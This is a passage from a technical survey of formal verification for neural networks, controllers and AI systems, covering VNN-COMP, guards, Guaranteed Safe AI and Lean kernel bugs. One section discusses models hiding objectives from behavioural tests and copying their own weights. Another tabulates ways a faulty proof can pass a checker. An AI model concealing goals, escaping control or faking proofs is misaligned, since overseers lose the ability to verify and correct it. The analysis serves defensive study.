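The checker can contain errors too. Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one, Imarabou, in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imarabou starts at the top of the tree, confirms each lemma, and checks that the two cases of every split cover both states of a ReLU. At each endpoint it adds up the constraints using exact arithmetic and looks for a contradiction. Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that if Imarabou finds one, the constraints at that endpoint have no solution. They had proved only some of the properties they needed for the splits and lemmas, so part of the checker was still unverified. Imarabou also handles large proofs less well than the C++ version.

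The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require proofs from all tools eventually. Even then, a proof based on exact arithmetic will apply only to an idealised network, because the processor that runs the real network rounds its results.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of ReLU networks. A ReLU function bends at a single point, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies computed values together and applies exponential functions to them. The vision transformers at VNN-COMP had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. These models classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The task was to prove that the classification stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

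A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most images with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly accepted everything would look perfect here. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Certificates would settle whether its proofs are correct.

Researchers have also verified networks that process text. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes POPQORN and Cert-RNN, which certify the robustness of recurrent networks (an older design that reads text one word at a time), and DeepT, which does so for transformers.

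The safeNLP benchmark comes closer to what people want from a chatbot. One of its two networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The researchers wrote many variations of each sentence and used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence, they found the smallest box containing all its variations and tried to prove that a small network classifies every point in it correctly. The proof succeeded for 418 boxes, and the other 662 contained counterexamples.

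These proofs cover only the small network, which has 128 neurons in its hidden layer. They don't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, and a new phrasing of the question could fall outside the box. A counterexample might also be a point that corresponds to no sentence. Such a network could still be useful as a filter in front of a larger model, one of the uses its designers suggest.

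*BlockCert* (2025) replaces a block of a transformer with an approximation that is easier to study. Its certificate records how closely the approximation matches the original block on a given set of data, and anyone can recompute the figures. The certificate resembles a reproducible test more than a proof about all inputs.

A frontier language model with a trillion parameters would be about 13 million times as large as the bigger vision transformer at VNN-COMP. Language models also have more complex inputs and outputs. An image classifier produces one answer from a fixed number of pixels, while a chatbot accepts prompts of varying length and produces a long series of tokens (words or parts of words), each of which becomes part of the input for the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, and similar strings of text can have opposite meanings.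 *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. It found that scaling to large models was a persistent problem and listed language models as a subject for future research. NeuralSAT's developers have since begun to adapt bounding methods to GPT models in a project called ZonoGPT.

### No formula for a harmful answer

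Even a verifier fast enough for a frontier model would need a definition of the set Y. For ACAS Xu, Y excludes one of five pieces of advice. For a chatbot, Y would have to contain all harmless answers and no harmful ones, and nobody has a formula for such a set. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation, notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these "typically do not have an analytical form".

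There are substitutes, but each proves something different. A supplier could prove that a chatbot never produces any phrase on a banned list, but the chatbot could still express the same idea in other words. A supplier could also train a second network to recognise harmful answers and define Y as every answer this network accepts. Y would then have an exact definition, but that definition would include the second network's mistakes. If the network accepted a dangerous answer, that answer would count as safe and the proof would still be valid.

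The set X is also hard to define. Ideally it would contain every input the network will receive in use, but there is no formula for "every photograph of a pedestrian". Cordeiro and colleagues explain that researchers therefore usually take inputs from the training data and define a small region around each one. This is why so many results concern robustness near those inputs.

Such results cover only inputs inside the checked regions, not those between them, and the regions can be tiny. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Robustness also differs from correctness, since a network can give the same wrong answer for a photograph and every slight variation of it, and a network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust.

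Greater robustness can also reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report figures for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. When each pixel could change by up to 2 of 255 steps, one network classified 84% of test images correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN could certify 66%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

Some researchers use a trained network to describe more realistic changes. One VNN-COMP benchmark places an image-generating network in front of a digit classifier, so that small changes to the generator's input slant the digit in the image. Six tools solved all 72 problems. But the proofs cover only the distortions the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these match real ones.

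Proofs about networks are most useful when the inputs are a few measurements and experts can state a rule for the output. The pump's maker might ask doctors for a rule such as "if the heart rate is below 40, recommend at most 5 millilitres an hour". With only a few inputs, a verifier could check that rule over every permitted combination of readings, including those unlike any patient's in the training data.

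### Statistical guarantees

If a supplier can't prove that a network meets a requirement, it can estimate how often the network fails. Suppose it tests 3,000 inputs drawn at random and finds no violation. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The supplier can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The calculation is the same for a network with 300 neurons or a trillion parameters, because it treats the network as a black box.

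Conformal prediction, a related method, measures how much a network's outputs vary across a random sample of inputs, then sets bounds that will contain the next output with a stated probability. Two VNN-COMP tools, NNV and n2v, offer it for networks too large for their exact methods.

These guarantees allow for failures. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day with a failure rate just under 0.1% could give almost 100,000 bad answers daily. The guarantees also apply only to inputs from the same source as the sample, so they don't cover attackers, who choose their prompts deliberately and can keep trying until one works.

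Sampling can miss failures even on small problems. SobolBox, another VNN-COMP tool, searches for a network's extreme outputs by testing many well-spread inputs. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, although its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox found 10 counterexamples, while the best tools found 12. It gave two incorrect answers, probably because its samples missed the other two counterexamples.

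Statistical results are also harder for a sceptical buyer to check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that tools with probabilistic guarantees do not yet produce proof certificates. A buyer can recalculate the confidence level, but has to trust that the supplier drew the sample fairly. A supplier who tested ten batches and reported only the one without failures could present a convincing but worthless figure. The buyer can prevent this by choosing the random inputs after the supplier has delivered the network.

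## Proofs about whole systems that contain a trained model

A proof about a network's outputs does not alone show that the machine containing the network is safe, because safety also depends on how the machine moves and what it encounters. But in some designs, a proof about the whole machine only has to establish one inequality about the network, which a network verifier can check, and in others it doesn't have to establish anything about the network.

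### The braking condition

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* uses the example of a car following another car that drives at constant speed. A network sets the rear car's acceleration. Let `p` be the gap between the cars, `v` the speed at which the gap is closing, and `B` the rate at which the rear car can brake. The cars crash if `p` reaches 0.

If the rear car brakes at rate `B`, the closing speed drops to zero after `v/B` seconds. It drops steadily, so its average is `v/2`, and the gap shrinks by average speed times time:

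```
(v/2) · (v/B) = v²/(2B)
```

Braking therefore prevents a crash only if `p > v²/(2B)`. At a closing speed of 20 metres a second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs a gap of more than 40 metres. During braking, the gap and the distance still needed shrink by the same amount, so if the condition is true when braking starts, it stays true.

The paper splits the proof that the cars never touch into three lemmas:

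1. The network has a certain property, which a network verifier can check.
2. Any network with this property gives the right commands after the program has scaled the sensor readings for the network and converted its output back into an acceleration.
3. Any controller that gives those commands keeps `p` above 0.

The third lemma involves the laws of motion but not the network's neurons. The last two lemmas hold for every network with the property, so a supplier who retrains the network has to prove only the first one again.

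In this toy example, the property requires the network to brake at rate `B` or harder whenever `p > v²/(2B)`. Such a network is safe but useless, since it brakes whenever the car has room to drive. The paper calls its training scenario "somewhat convoluted".

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, give the network more freedom. Their controller makes a decision at least every `T` seconds. It may always brake fully, and it may choose another acceleration if the car will still have room to brake afterwards. For an acceleration `a` of zero or more, the gap shrinks by `vT + aT²/2` before the next decision, and the closing speed rises to `v + aT`. The choice is safe if:

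```
p > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B)
```

With one decision a second, the car in the example needs more than 60 metres to hold its speed and 69.4 metres to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. (Gentle braking has a similar formula.)

Teuber and colleagues start from a proof that every controller obeying such rules avoids a crash on a trip of any length. A tool turns the rules into a formula relating sensor readings to permitted outputs. They then check that the network satisfies the formula in every state from which the car can still stop. Ordinary network verifiers can't handle the formula's squares and products, so their program approximates these with straight lines and rechecks each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. The program took between 47 and 300 seconds to prove a cruise-control network safe or list all its failures.

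The method did worse on networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, each with 270 ReLUs. Teuber and colleagues examined eight cases, one for each piece of advice the pilot might already be following, and proved only two safe. In one of the others, the network advises a climbing pilot to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The two proofs assume that the other aircraft flies level. Without that assumption, even a partial search found failures in both cases. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but their analysis showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input range.

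Earlier work used a pen-and-paper argument to combine the proof about physics with the result about the network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) combines them inside proof assistants. It uses the team's language, Vehicle, which sends the same property to the verifier Marabou and to the proof assistant, so the two halves of the proof can't rely on different statements without anyone noticing.

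Their main example is close to the infusion pump. A network reads the concentration of a drug in the patient's blood, along with temperature, white-cell count, age and weight, and chooses the next dose. It must satisfy one condition:

```
current concentration + peak the new dose would cause alone ≤ safe limit
```

The device must also wait until earlier doses have peaked, so that the drug already in the blood can only decline. Under these conditions, a concentration that is safe before a dose remains safe afterwards. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines extends this to any number of doses. Marabou confirmed the condition for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

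The proof treats the body as a single container of blood that absorbs and eliminates the drug at known rates, so it doesn't cover a patient whose kidneys start to fail. It also covers temperatures only up to 40 °C, and Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it. Daggitt and colleagues expect that Marabou's proof certificates could solve this last problem.

### Verified guards

Even one inequality may be too much to prove about a large network. The alternative is to check each command while the car is driving:

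```
a = network(readings)
if safe(a) then use a
else brake at B
```

Here `safe(a)` is the formula above. The proof is now about a few lines of ordinary code. Like the proof of the pump's limiter, it holds whatever the network outputs, even if somebody has tampered with the network.

Engineers have several names for such guards. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects or replaces an unsafe command, from a safety filter, which changes the command as little as possible. The pump's limiter is a safety filter. In runtime assurance, a monitor switches control to a trusted backup when the system leaves its permitted range.

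A guard that detects danger can only raise an alarm unless it has a backup to switch to. The backup must also be able to bring the system to safety from any state in which the backup might take over. A car's backup can be to brake, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs a different one.

Guards are attractive mainly because the supplier can retrain the network every week without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying guards violates the conditions that make this possible. A guard's safety argument can easily come to depend on a trained network. If a second network estimates `p` from camera images, for example, the proof covers only the estimated gap, and an error of 30 metres could cause a crash without the guard detecting the danger.

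The car example has other assumptions that can fail. If a third car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the braking condition may already be false, and then the proof does not apply. `B` must also be available when the guard has to brake, which is harder to ensure if another supplier's software uses the same brakes. The guard also makes the car less useful, because a car that brakes for every doubtful reading is safe but unpleasant, and its owner may switch the guard off.

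*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a way to make the guard's corrections before delivery. The method replaces the network's commands in a finite set of regions, so the finished controller needs neither a separate backup nor any safety reasoning while it runs. Finding those regions requires verifying the network, so the method is of little use for a network too large to verify.

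### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

The braking condition was easy to find because cars in a lane move simply. For a walking robot, nobody may know the equivalent. A barrier function expresses the same idea in a general form. It assigns a number `h` to every state of the system, and a checker has to confirm three conditions:

1. `h` is greater than 0 in every permitted starting state.
2. `h` is 0 or less in every unsafe state.
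3. If `h` is greater than 0 now, it stays greater than 0 until the controller's next decision.

Together, these conditions imply that the system never reaches an unsafe state, by the same reasoning used for a loop invariant. For the car, `h = p − v²/(2B)` works. A crash makes `h` zero or negative, and full braking leaves `h` unchanged. Applying the third condition to an acceleration `a` gives the formula for `safe(a)`.

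A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a target, as when a drone returns to its hovering position after a gust. The function is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and its value must keep falling until the system reaches the target.

If nobody can work out such a function, researchers can train a second network to compute it. The checker doesn't need to trust this network, just as Necula and Lee's kernel didn't need to trust a supplier's loop invariant. But the conditions are hard to verify, because they must hold in every state and the third involves the controller, the barrier network and the physics together. In 2024 Teuber and colleagues reported that earlier work with guarantees for unlimited time had not gone beyond 30 neurons in comparable settings, and that some researchers skipped the verification.

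### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of reasoning to far more capable AI. Their co-authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. The framework has three components:

| Component | What it provides | In the car example | Weakest and strongest versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings | Equations of motion, `B`, `T`, a front car at constant speed | No explicit model; a specification that holds in every possible world |
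| Safety specification | The effects that are acceptable | `p > 0` | None; everything humans want in all contexts |
| Verifier | A quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification | The proof | No guarantee; a proof short enough for people to read |

The guarantee can be a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on its probability. Either way, it holds only under the assumptions of the world model. The theorem about the car is true, but on ice `B` might be 1 instead of 5, and the car would then need 200 metres to stop instead of 40.

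Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be conservative. It can allow a set of possible behaviours for the driver in front instead of predicting one, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them. For example, if the rear car travels at 30 metres a second and the front car at 10, the rear car needs a gap of 90 metres instead of 40 when the model allows that the front car might stop instantly at any moment. This makes the model less precise, but the proof covers more of what could happen.

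They also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering `n` steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least `(1 − ε)ⁿ`. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this bound is 99.6% after an hour and practically zero after a year of continuous operation. By then the proof gives little reason to believe the system is safe, although it may still be.

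### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees will not cover the AI threats people worry about most, because proofs apply to systems of symbols rather than to the world. Engineers used formal verification to look for flaws in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk.

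Dickson also objects that serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating years of its effects in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The initial conditions are also unknown. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Finally, some properties are hard to define. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

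One reply is that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the framework makes. Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that a specification can include probabilities of harm, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. This correction is fair, but it doesn't make the models easier to build.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model needs to be accurate but not exact. For example, guaranteeing that a temperature stays below 50 degrees doesn't require predicting the temperature itself. Ammann suggests that one could show a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. To handle errors in the model, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with observations and switches to a backup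 controller if they diverge.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro disputes Dickson's choice of problem. He says that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to list the permitted DNA sequences, not for a machine to work out which ones are harmful. A "gatekeeper" between the AI and the DNA synthesiser would reject any sequence not on the list. The AI could reason in any way, but it would have to supply a proof that its request meets the specification.

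Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework's paper took shape, called the programme "vaporware". He thinks that a model broad enough to be sound will usually be too vague to prove anything useful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He also notes that the framework's advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is needed.

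### Which objections survive

For a machine with few ways to act, Dickson's objections mostly become ordinary engineering problems. The car's controller needs two measurements with known error limits and no map of anyone's brain. "Never touch the car in front" has an exact meaning. The incomplete model is still a weakness, but every assumption, such as the minimum value of `B`, can be listed in the assurance case with its own tests. Because the guarantee depends on the model, it makes sense to monitor for signs that the model is wrong, although Hatfield-Dodds thinks a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

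The DNA synthesiser shows how much the choice of specification matters. A supplier could prove that the software makes only sequences on an approved list, because that is a property of ordinary code. The board would then have to judge the biology, and researchers would have to wait for its approval before making anything new. Ammann's protein test would allow more freedom, but almost all of Dickson's objection still applies. Someone would have to predict reliably how proteins bind, and a sequence that encodes a toxin can do harm without producing a virus.

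All the objections still apply to a general-purpose agent. An agent that can send email can affect the world through anyone who reads its messages, so the world model would have to include those readers. Ammann concedes that the framework is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. When one commenter asked for a sound model of human psychology, another suggested limiting how many bits of information the AI may send to people. Nobody knows how many bits are safe, and a strict limit would rule out most of what people use AI for.

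A guard can still enforce narrow rules on an agent, such as a spending limit or a ban on deleting files, but the agent could do damage through a series of steps that each obey the rules. If a rule depends on what an action means, a check can only establish that the action probably obeys it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes such a check for changes to cloud systems proposed by AI agents. The software strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is harmless can be wrong.

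*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves the broader result that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. The result depends heavily on the paper's definitions. "Safe" means that the system never makes a false claim, and "generally intelligent" means that it always matches or exceeds human ability. The theorem does not cover a system that people could outperform on a few questions, and such a system might still be extremely useful or extremely dangerous.

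### Hidden objectives and behavioural tests

Governments are starting to ask for evidence about these general systems. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents and found growing demand for evidence that an AI has no hidden objectives, will remain under control and cannot help cause a catastrophe. Developers mostly respond with behavioural tests, including attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour.

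Such tests can show that a model has an ability or a bias, but they can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one. More tests of the same kind do not help if the model can recognise them.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that such claims require and the access that independent testers have. All seven of their main cases have this gap to some degree. They rate California's law SB-53 worst because it kept an earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped that bill's requirement for an outside safety assessment. They acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement, but the argument about concealment does not depend on them.

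Seth and Sankarapu propose giving testers access to the model's internals. In one study they cite, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. This is promising, but it is statistical evidence from known examples, and a new kind of deception might look different inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

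A proof cannot directly show that a model has no hidden objective, because no formula expresses that property, just as none expresses "harmless answer". But a proof can sometimes make the objective matter less. If the guard works and its assumptions hold, the car will not hit the one in front, even if the network has learned to aim for it. A developer could likewise prove that the software on a server gives the model no way to copy its own weights to another machine. This would be evidence about one route to losing control, though it would not cover a model that persuades an employee to copy the weights.

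Regulators could use such proofs if they asked for limits on what a system can do as well as assurances about what it intends. Those limits might cover most of the danger from a car or a DNA synthesiser, but much of the danger from a chatbot comes from the text it is supposed to produce, where the gap that Seth and Sankarapu describe remains.

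## What a proof checker establishes and how a worthless proof can pass

A proof checker either accepts or rejects a supplier's proof, whether the proof is about a decompression library, a small network or a car's guard. Acceptance means that the stated theorem follows from the stated axioms and definitions, but, as Lean's reference manual points out, the theorem may not be the one the reader had in mind. The recipient also has to trust the checker, which may contain bugs.

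### Small kernels

Lean users and AI agents build most proofs with tactics, programs that search for a proof of a goal. Tactics can be long, sophisticated and full of bugs. Each one has to output a proof term, a complete record of the inferences, and the kernel checks the term without regard to how the tactic found it. According to Lean's documentation, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten Lean's soundness.

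The kernel has to be correct, and experts disagree about how best to ensure that. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues for making it smaller. The kernels of Lean and Rocq have built-in rules for recursive data types or functions, and several bugs have come from this code. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few axioms and derive these features outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot create a contradiction. Lean's developers rely more on having several kernels, written by different people in different languages, so that a false proof would have to pass all of them.

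### Five ways to pass a faulty pump

Suppose that the infusion pump's supplier has mistyped the cap, as in the earlier example. In Lean, where `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards, the program is:

```
def out (r : Nat) : Nat := if r > 50 then 500 else r
```

The requirement that `out r ≤ 50` for every `r` is false, since a request for 60 gives 500. Any of the following lines could still help the supplier produce a file that looks like a proof:

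| Flaw | Line in the supplier's file | Test that catches it | Human reader needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading definition | `def limit := 500` | Read the definitions behind the theorem | Yes |
| Premise that can never hold | `theorem ok (r : Nat) (h : r < 0) : out r ≤ 50` | Ask for a realistic case that satisfies the premise | Yes |
| Added axiom | `axiom ok (r : Nat) : out r ≤ 50` | List the axioms that the theorem uses | Only to judge unfamiliar axioms |
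| Skipped check | `set_option debug.skipKernelTC true` | Run the finished proof through a kernel again | No |
| Kernel bug | `theorem ok (r : Nat) : out r ≤ 50 := bug.elim` | Run other kernels | No |

With the misleading definition, the supplier proves `out r ≤ limit`, which is true. The theorem with the impossible premise is also true, but it applies to no requests because no `Nat` is below 0. In the last line, `bug` stands for a "proof" of a contradiction that a faulty kernel has accepted. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so one such bug is enough to prove any theorem.

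In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Lean's three standard axioms are harmless. `sorryAx` means part of the proof is missing, and a name containing `_native` means the proof relies on running compiled code, so trusting the proof also requires trusting Lean's compiler.

Real cases are harder to spot. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI tool that had to formalise the deliberately wrong step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool declared `x` a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false step became provable.

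Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, planted a flaw in a definition. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The flawed definition required only that the sum minus the even number equal 0. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 6 − 20 = 0, and 3 + 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, although 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for all but one of the 999,998 numbers tested. If the pump's specification had the same flaw, with `out r − r = 0` written for "the output equals the request", a pump that never delivers anything would pass.

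In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small Lean files, six of them deceptive. All seven compiled without an error. Printing the axioms exposed two of the deceptive files, and replaying the proof exposed one. The other three also passed a separate kernel, and only someone reading the definitions could catch them.

### The Lean kernel bug

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" written with the help of AI. Both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main independent one, accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

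Lean's creator explains the cause in a report published on August 1 (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The kernel mishandled nested data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To check such a type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If the data did not use one of the type's parameters, that parameter disappeared in the process, so the kernel never checked the expression the author had supplied for it. An author could supply an ill-formed expression and use it to derive a contradiction.

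Lean's normal front end rejects such expressions, but a program can bypass it and send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura opposed suggestions to ban such programs. He argued that the kernel has to reject bad input by itself, because an attacker could also write the compiled proof files directly.

Nanoda did check the parameters, but because of an unrelated bug, it did not verify a type name in expressions that pick out one field of a record. The supposed disproof put an expression that exploited this bug in a place the official kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug a week earlier, so the trick worked only on an outdated copy of nanoda. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part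 of the code. A second checker therefore helps less if it shares code with the first or is out of date.

The bug mainly endangered people who accept proofs from strangers, since exploiting it required deliberate trickery. According to Lean's release notes (2026), it worked even against comparator, the tool Lean recommends for possibly malicious proofs. A security notice from Openwall (2026) compared the danger to a compromised software supply chain, because one malicious package could pass false results to every system that relied on it.

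Lean's developers then searched for more bugs with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI and an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found several other mistakes in the official kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them. Two days before de Moura's report, Paulson had written that he knew of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. Nanoda's record weakens that objection, although these errors came from a search by Lean's own developers and not from a dishonest supplier. Proof terms also let a buyer check a proof without rerunning the supplier's proof script, which would mean running the supplier's code, though Paulson considers them a waste of memory.

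A sound kernel is still not enough if the software around it is faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the function that Lean uses to cut up strings of text. The bug caused Lean to display a nonsensical proof of the theorem with the blue marks that mean "checked".

Since October, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it never accepts a contradiction. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche but not in the compiler that builds it. Because a bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in Rust's compiler too, the developers used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and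 proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds, but de Moura says that the additional kernels do not yet scale to the largest developments, which AI has made much longer.

### Four questions about AI-written proofs

In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, lists four questions to ask before believing such code:

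1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be 0. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

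Some statements are too long to judge at a glance. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. One commentator wrote in a post that they had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. A formal specification of a processor or a network protocol can have the same problem.

Compiling the code can also be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking a proof is easier than producing one, but a hospital that buys an infusion pump may not own such a machine, and if it borrows one from the supplier, it has to trust the supplier again.

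Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind that website's pages, which AI models write. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26. But when AI agents compared the files with the website's descriptions of them, they found 13 descriptions that claimed more than the files proved. This is a small sample from one site, but it suggests that the descriptions were less reliable than the kernels.

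### Bugs in verified systems

Verified software shows a similar pattern in use. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

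Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim assumed that one read from the network always returns a complete request, so a request that arrived in pieces could crash the server. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages.

Three bugs were in the verification tools, and one of them effectively skipped a check. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message. If the solver crashed, a later message reported it, so the build program missed the crash, reported success and built the software. It would even approve a program that asserted something false.

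The other two bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that ignores repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. A customer's request to add 1 to a counter could then have added 2. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant their specification to cover this. In Chapar, a test asserted a condition the program had just checked, so the test could never fail.

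Fonseca and colleagues suggest two easy tests. One is to give the verifier an obviously wrong program and confirm that it reports an error. The other is to break the real program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. If the proof still passes, the specification is missing something. With these and other tests, their toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The three systems were research prototypes, so the counts may not apply to commercial products.

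Tests of the verified compiler CompCert support the same conclusion. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, fed random programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed and silently produced wrong code at some point. But a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) says that CompCert had none of the bugs they found in the middle stages of all the other compilers. After about six years of processor time, they had not found the early 2011 version producing wrong code. The problems in earlier versions were mostly in parts that the proof did not cover, such as the stage that reads the C source. Regehr, one of the researchers, notes that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right.

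### When an accepted proof implies a safe deployment

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof of safety guarantees a safe deployment:

- **Sound checker:** it accepts only genuine proofs.
- **Consistent theory:** the axioms do not contradict one another.
- **Adequate definitions:** the formal definition of "safe" captures what people mean by it.
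- **Adequate schema:** the mathematical model represents everything the deployed system can do.

If the checker is sound, its acceptance shows that a proof exists. If the theory is also consistent, the program in the model meets its formal specification. If the definitions are adequate, meeting that specification means the program is safe as people understand safety, and if the schema is adequate, the result also holds for the real machine.

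Consistency is enough for the second of these steps because safety claims have the form "no input leads to a violation after any number of execution steps", which logicians call a Π₁ statement. If such a claim is false, some input causes a violation after a finite number of execution steps. Simulating that run amounts to a proof that the program is unsafe, so a theory that also proved the program safe would contradict itself.

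No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency, so all proofs in the theory rest on the same assumption that it is consistent, which logicians have studied for a century. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that for a large class of statements, including safety claims of this form, Lean's logic proves exactly what standard set theory proves with an added axiom about very large infinite sets. A buyer who accepts set theory with this axiom has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic, though they may still doubt its code.

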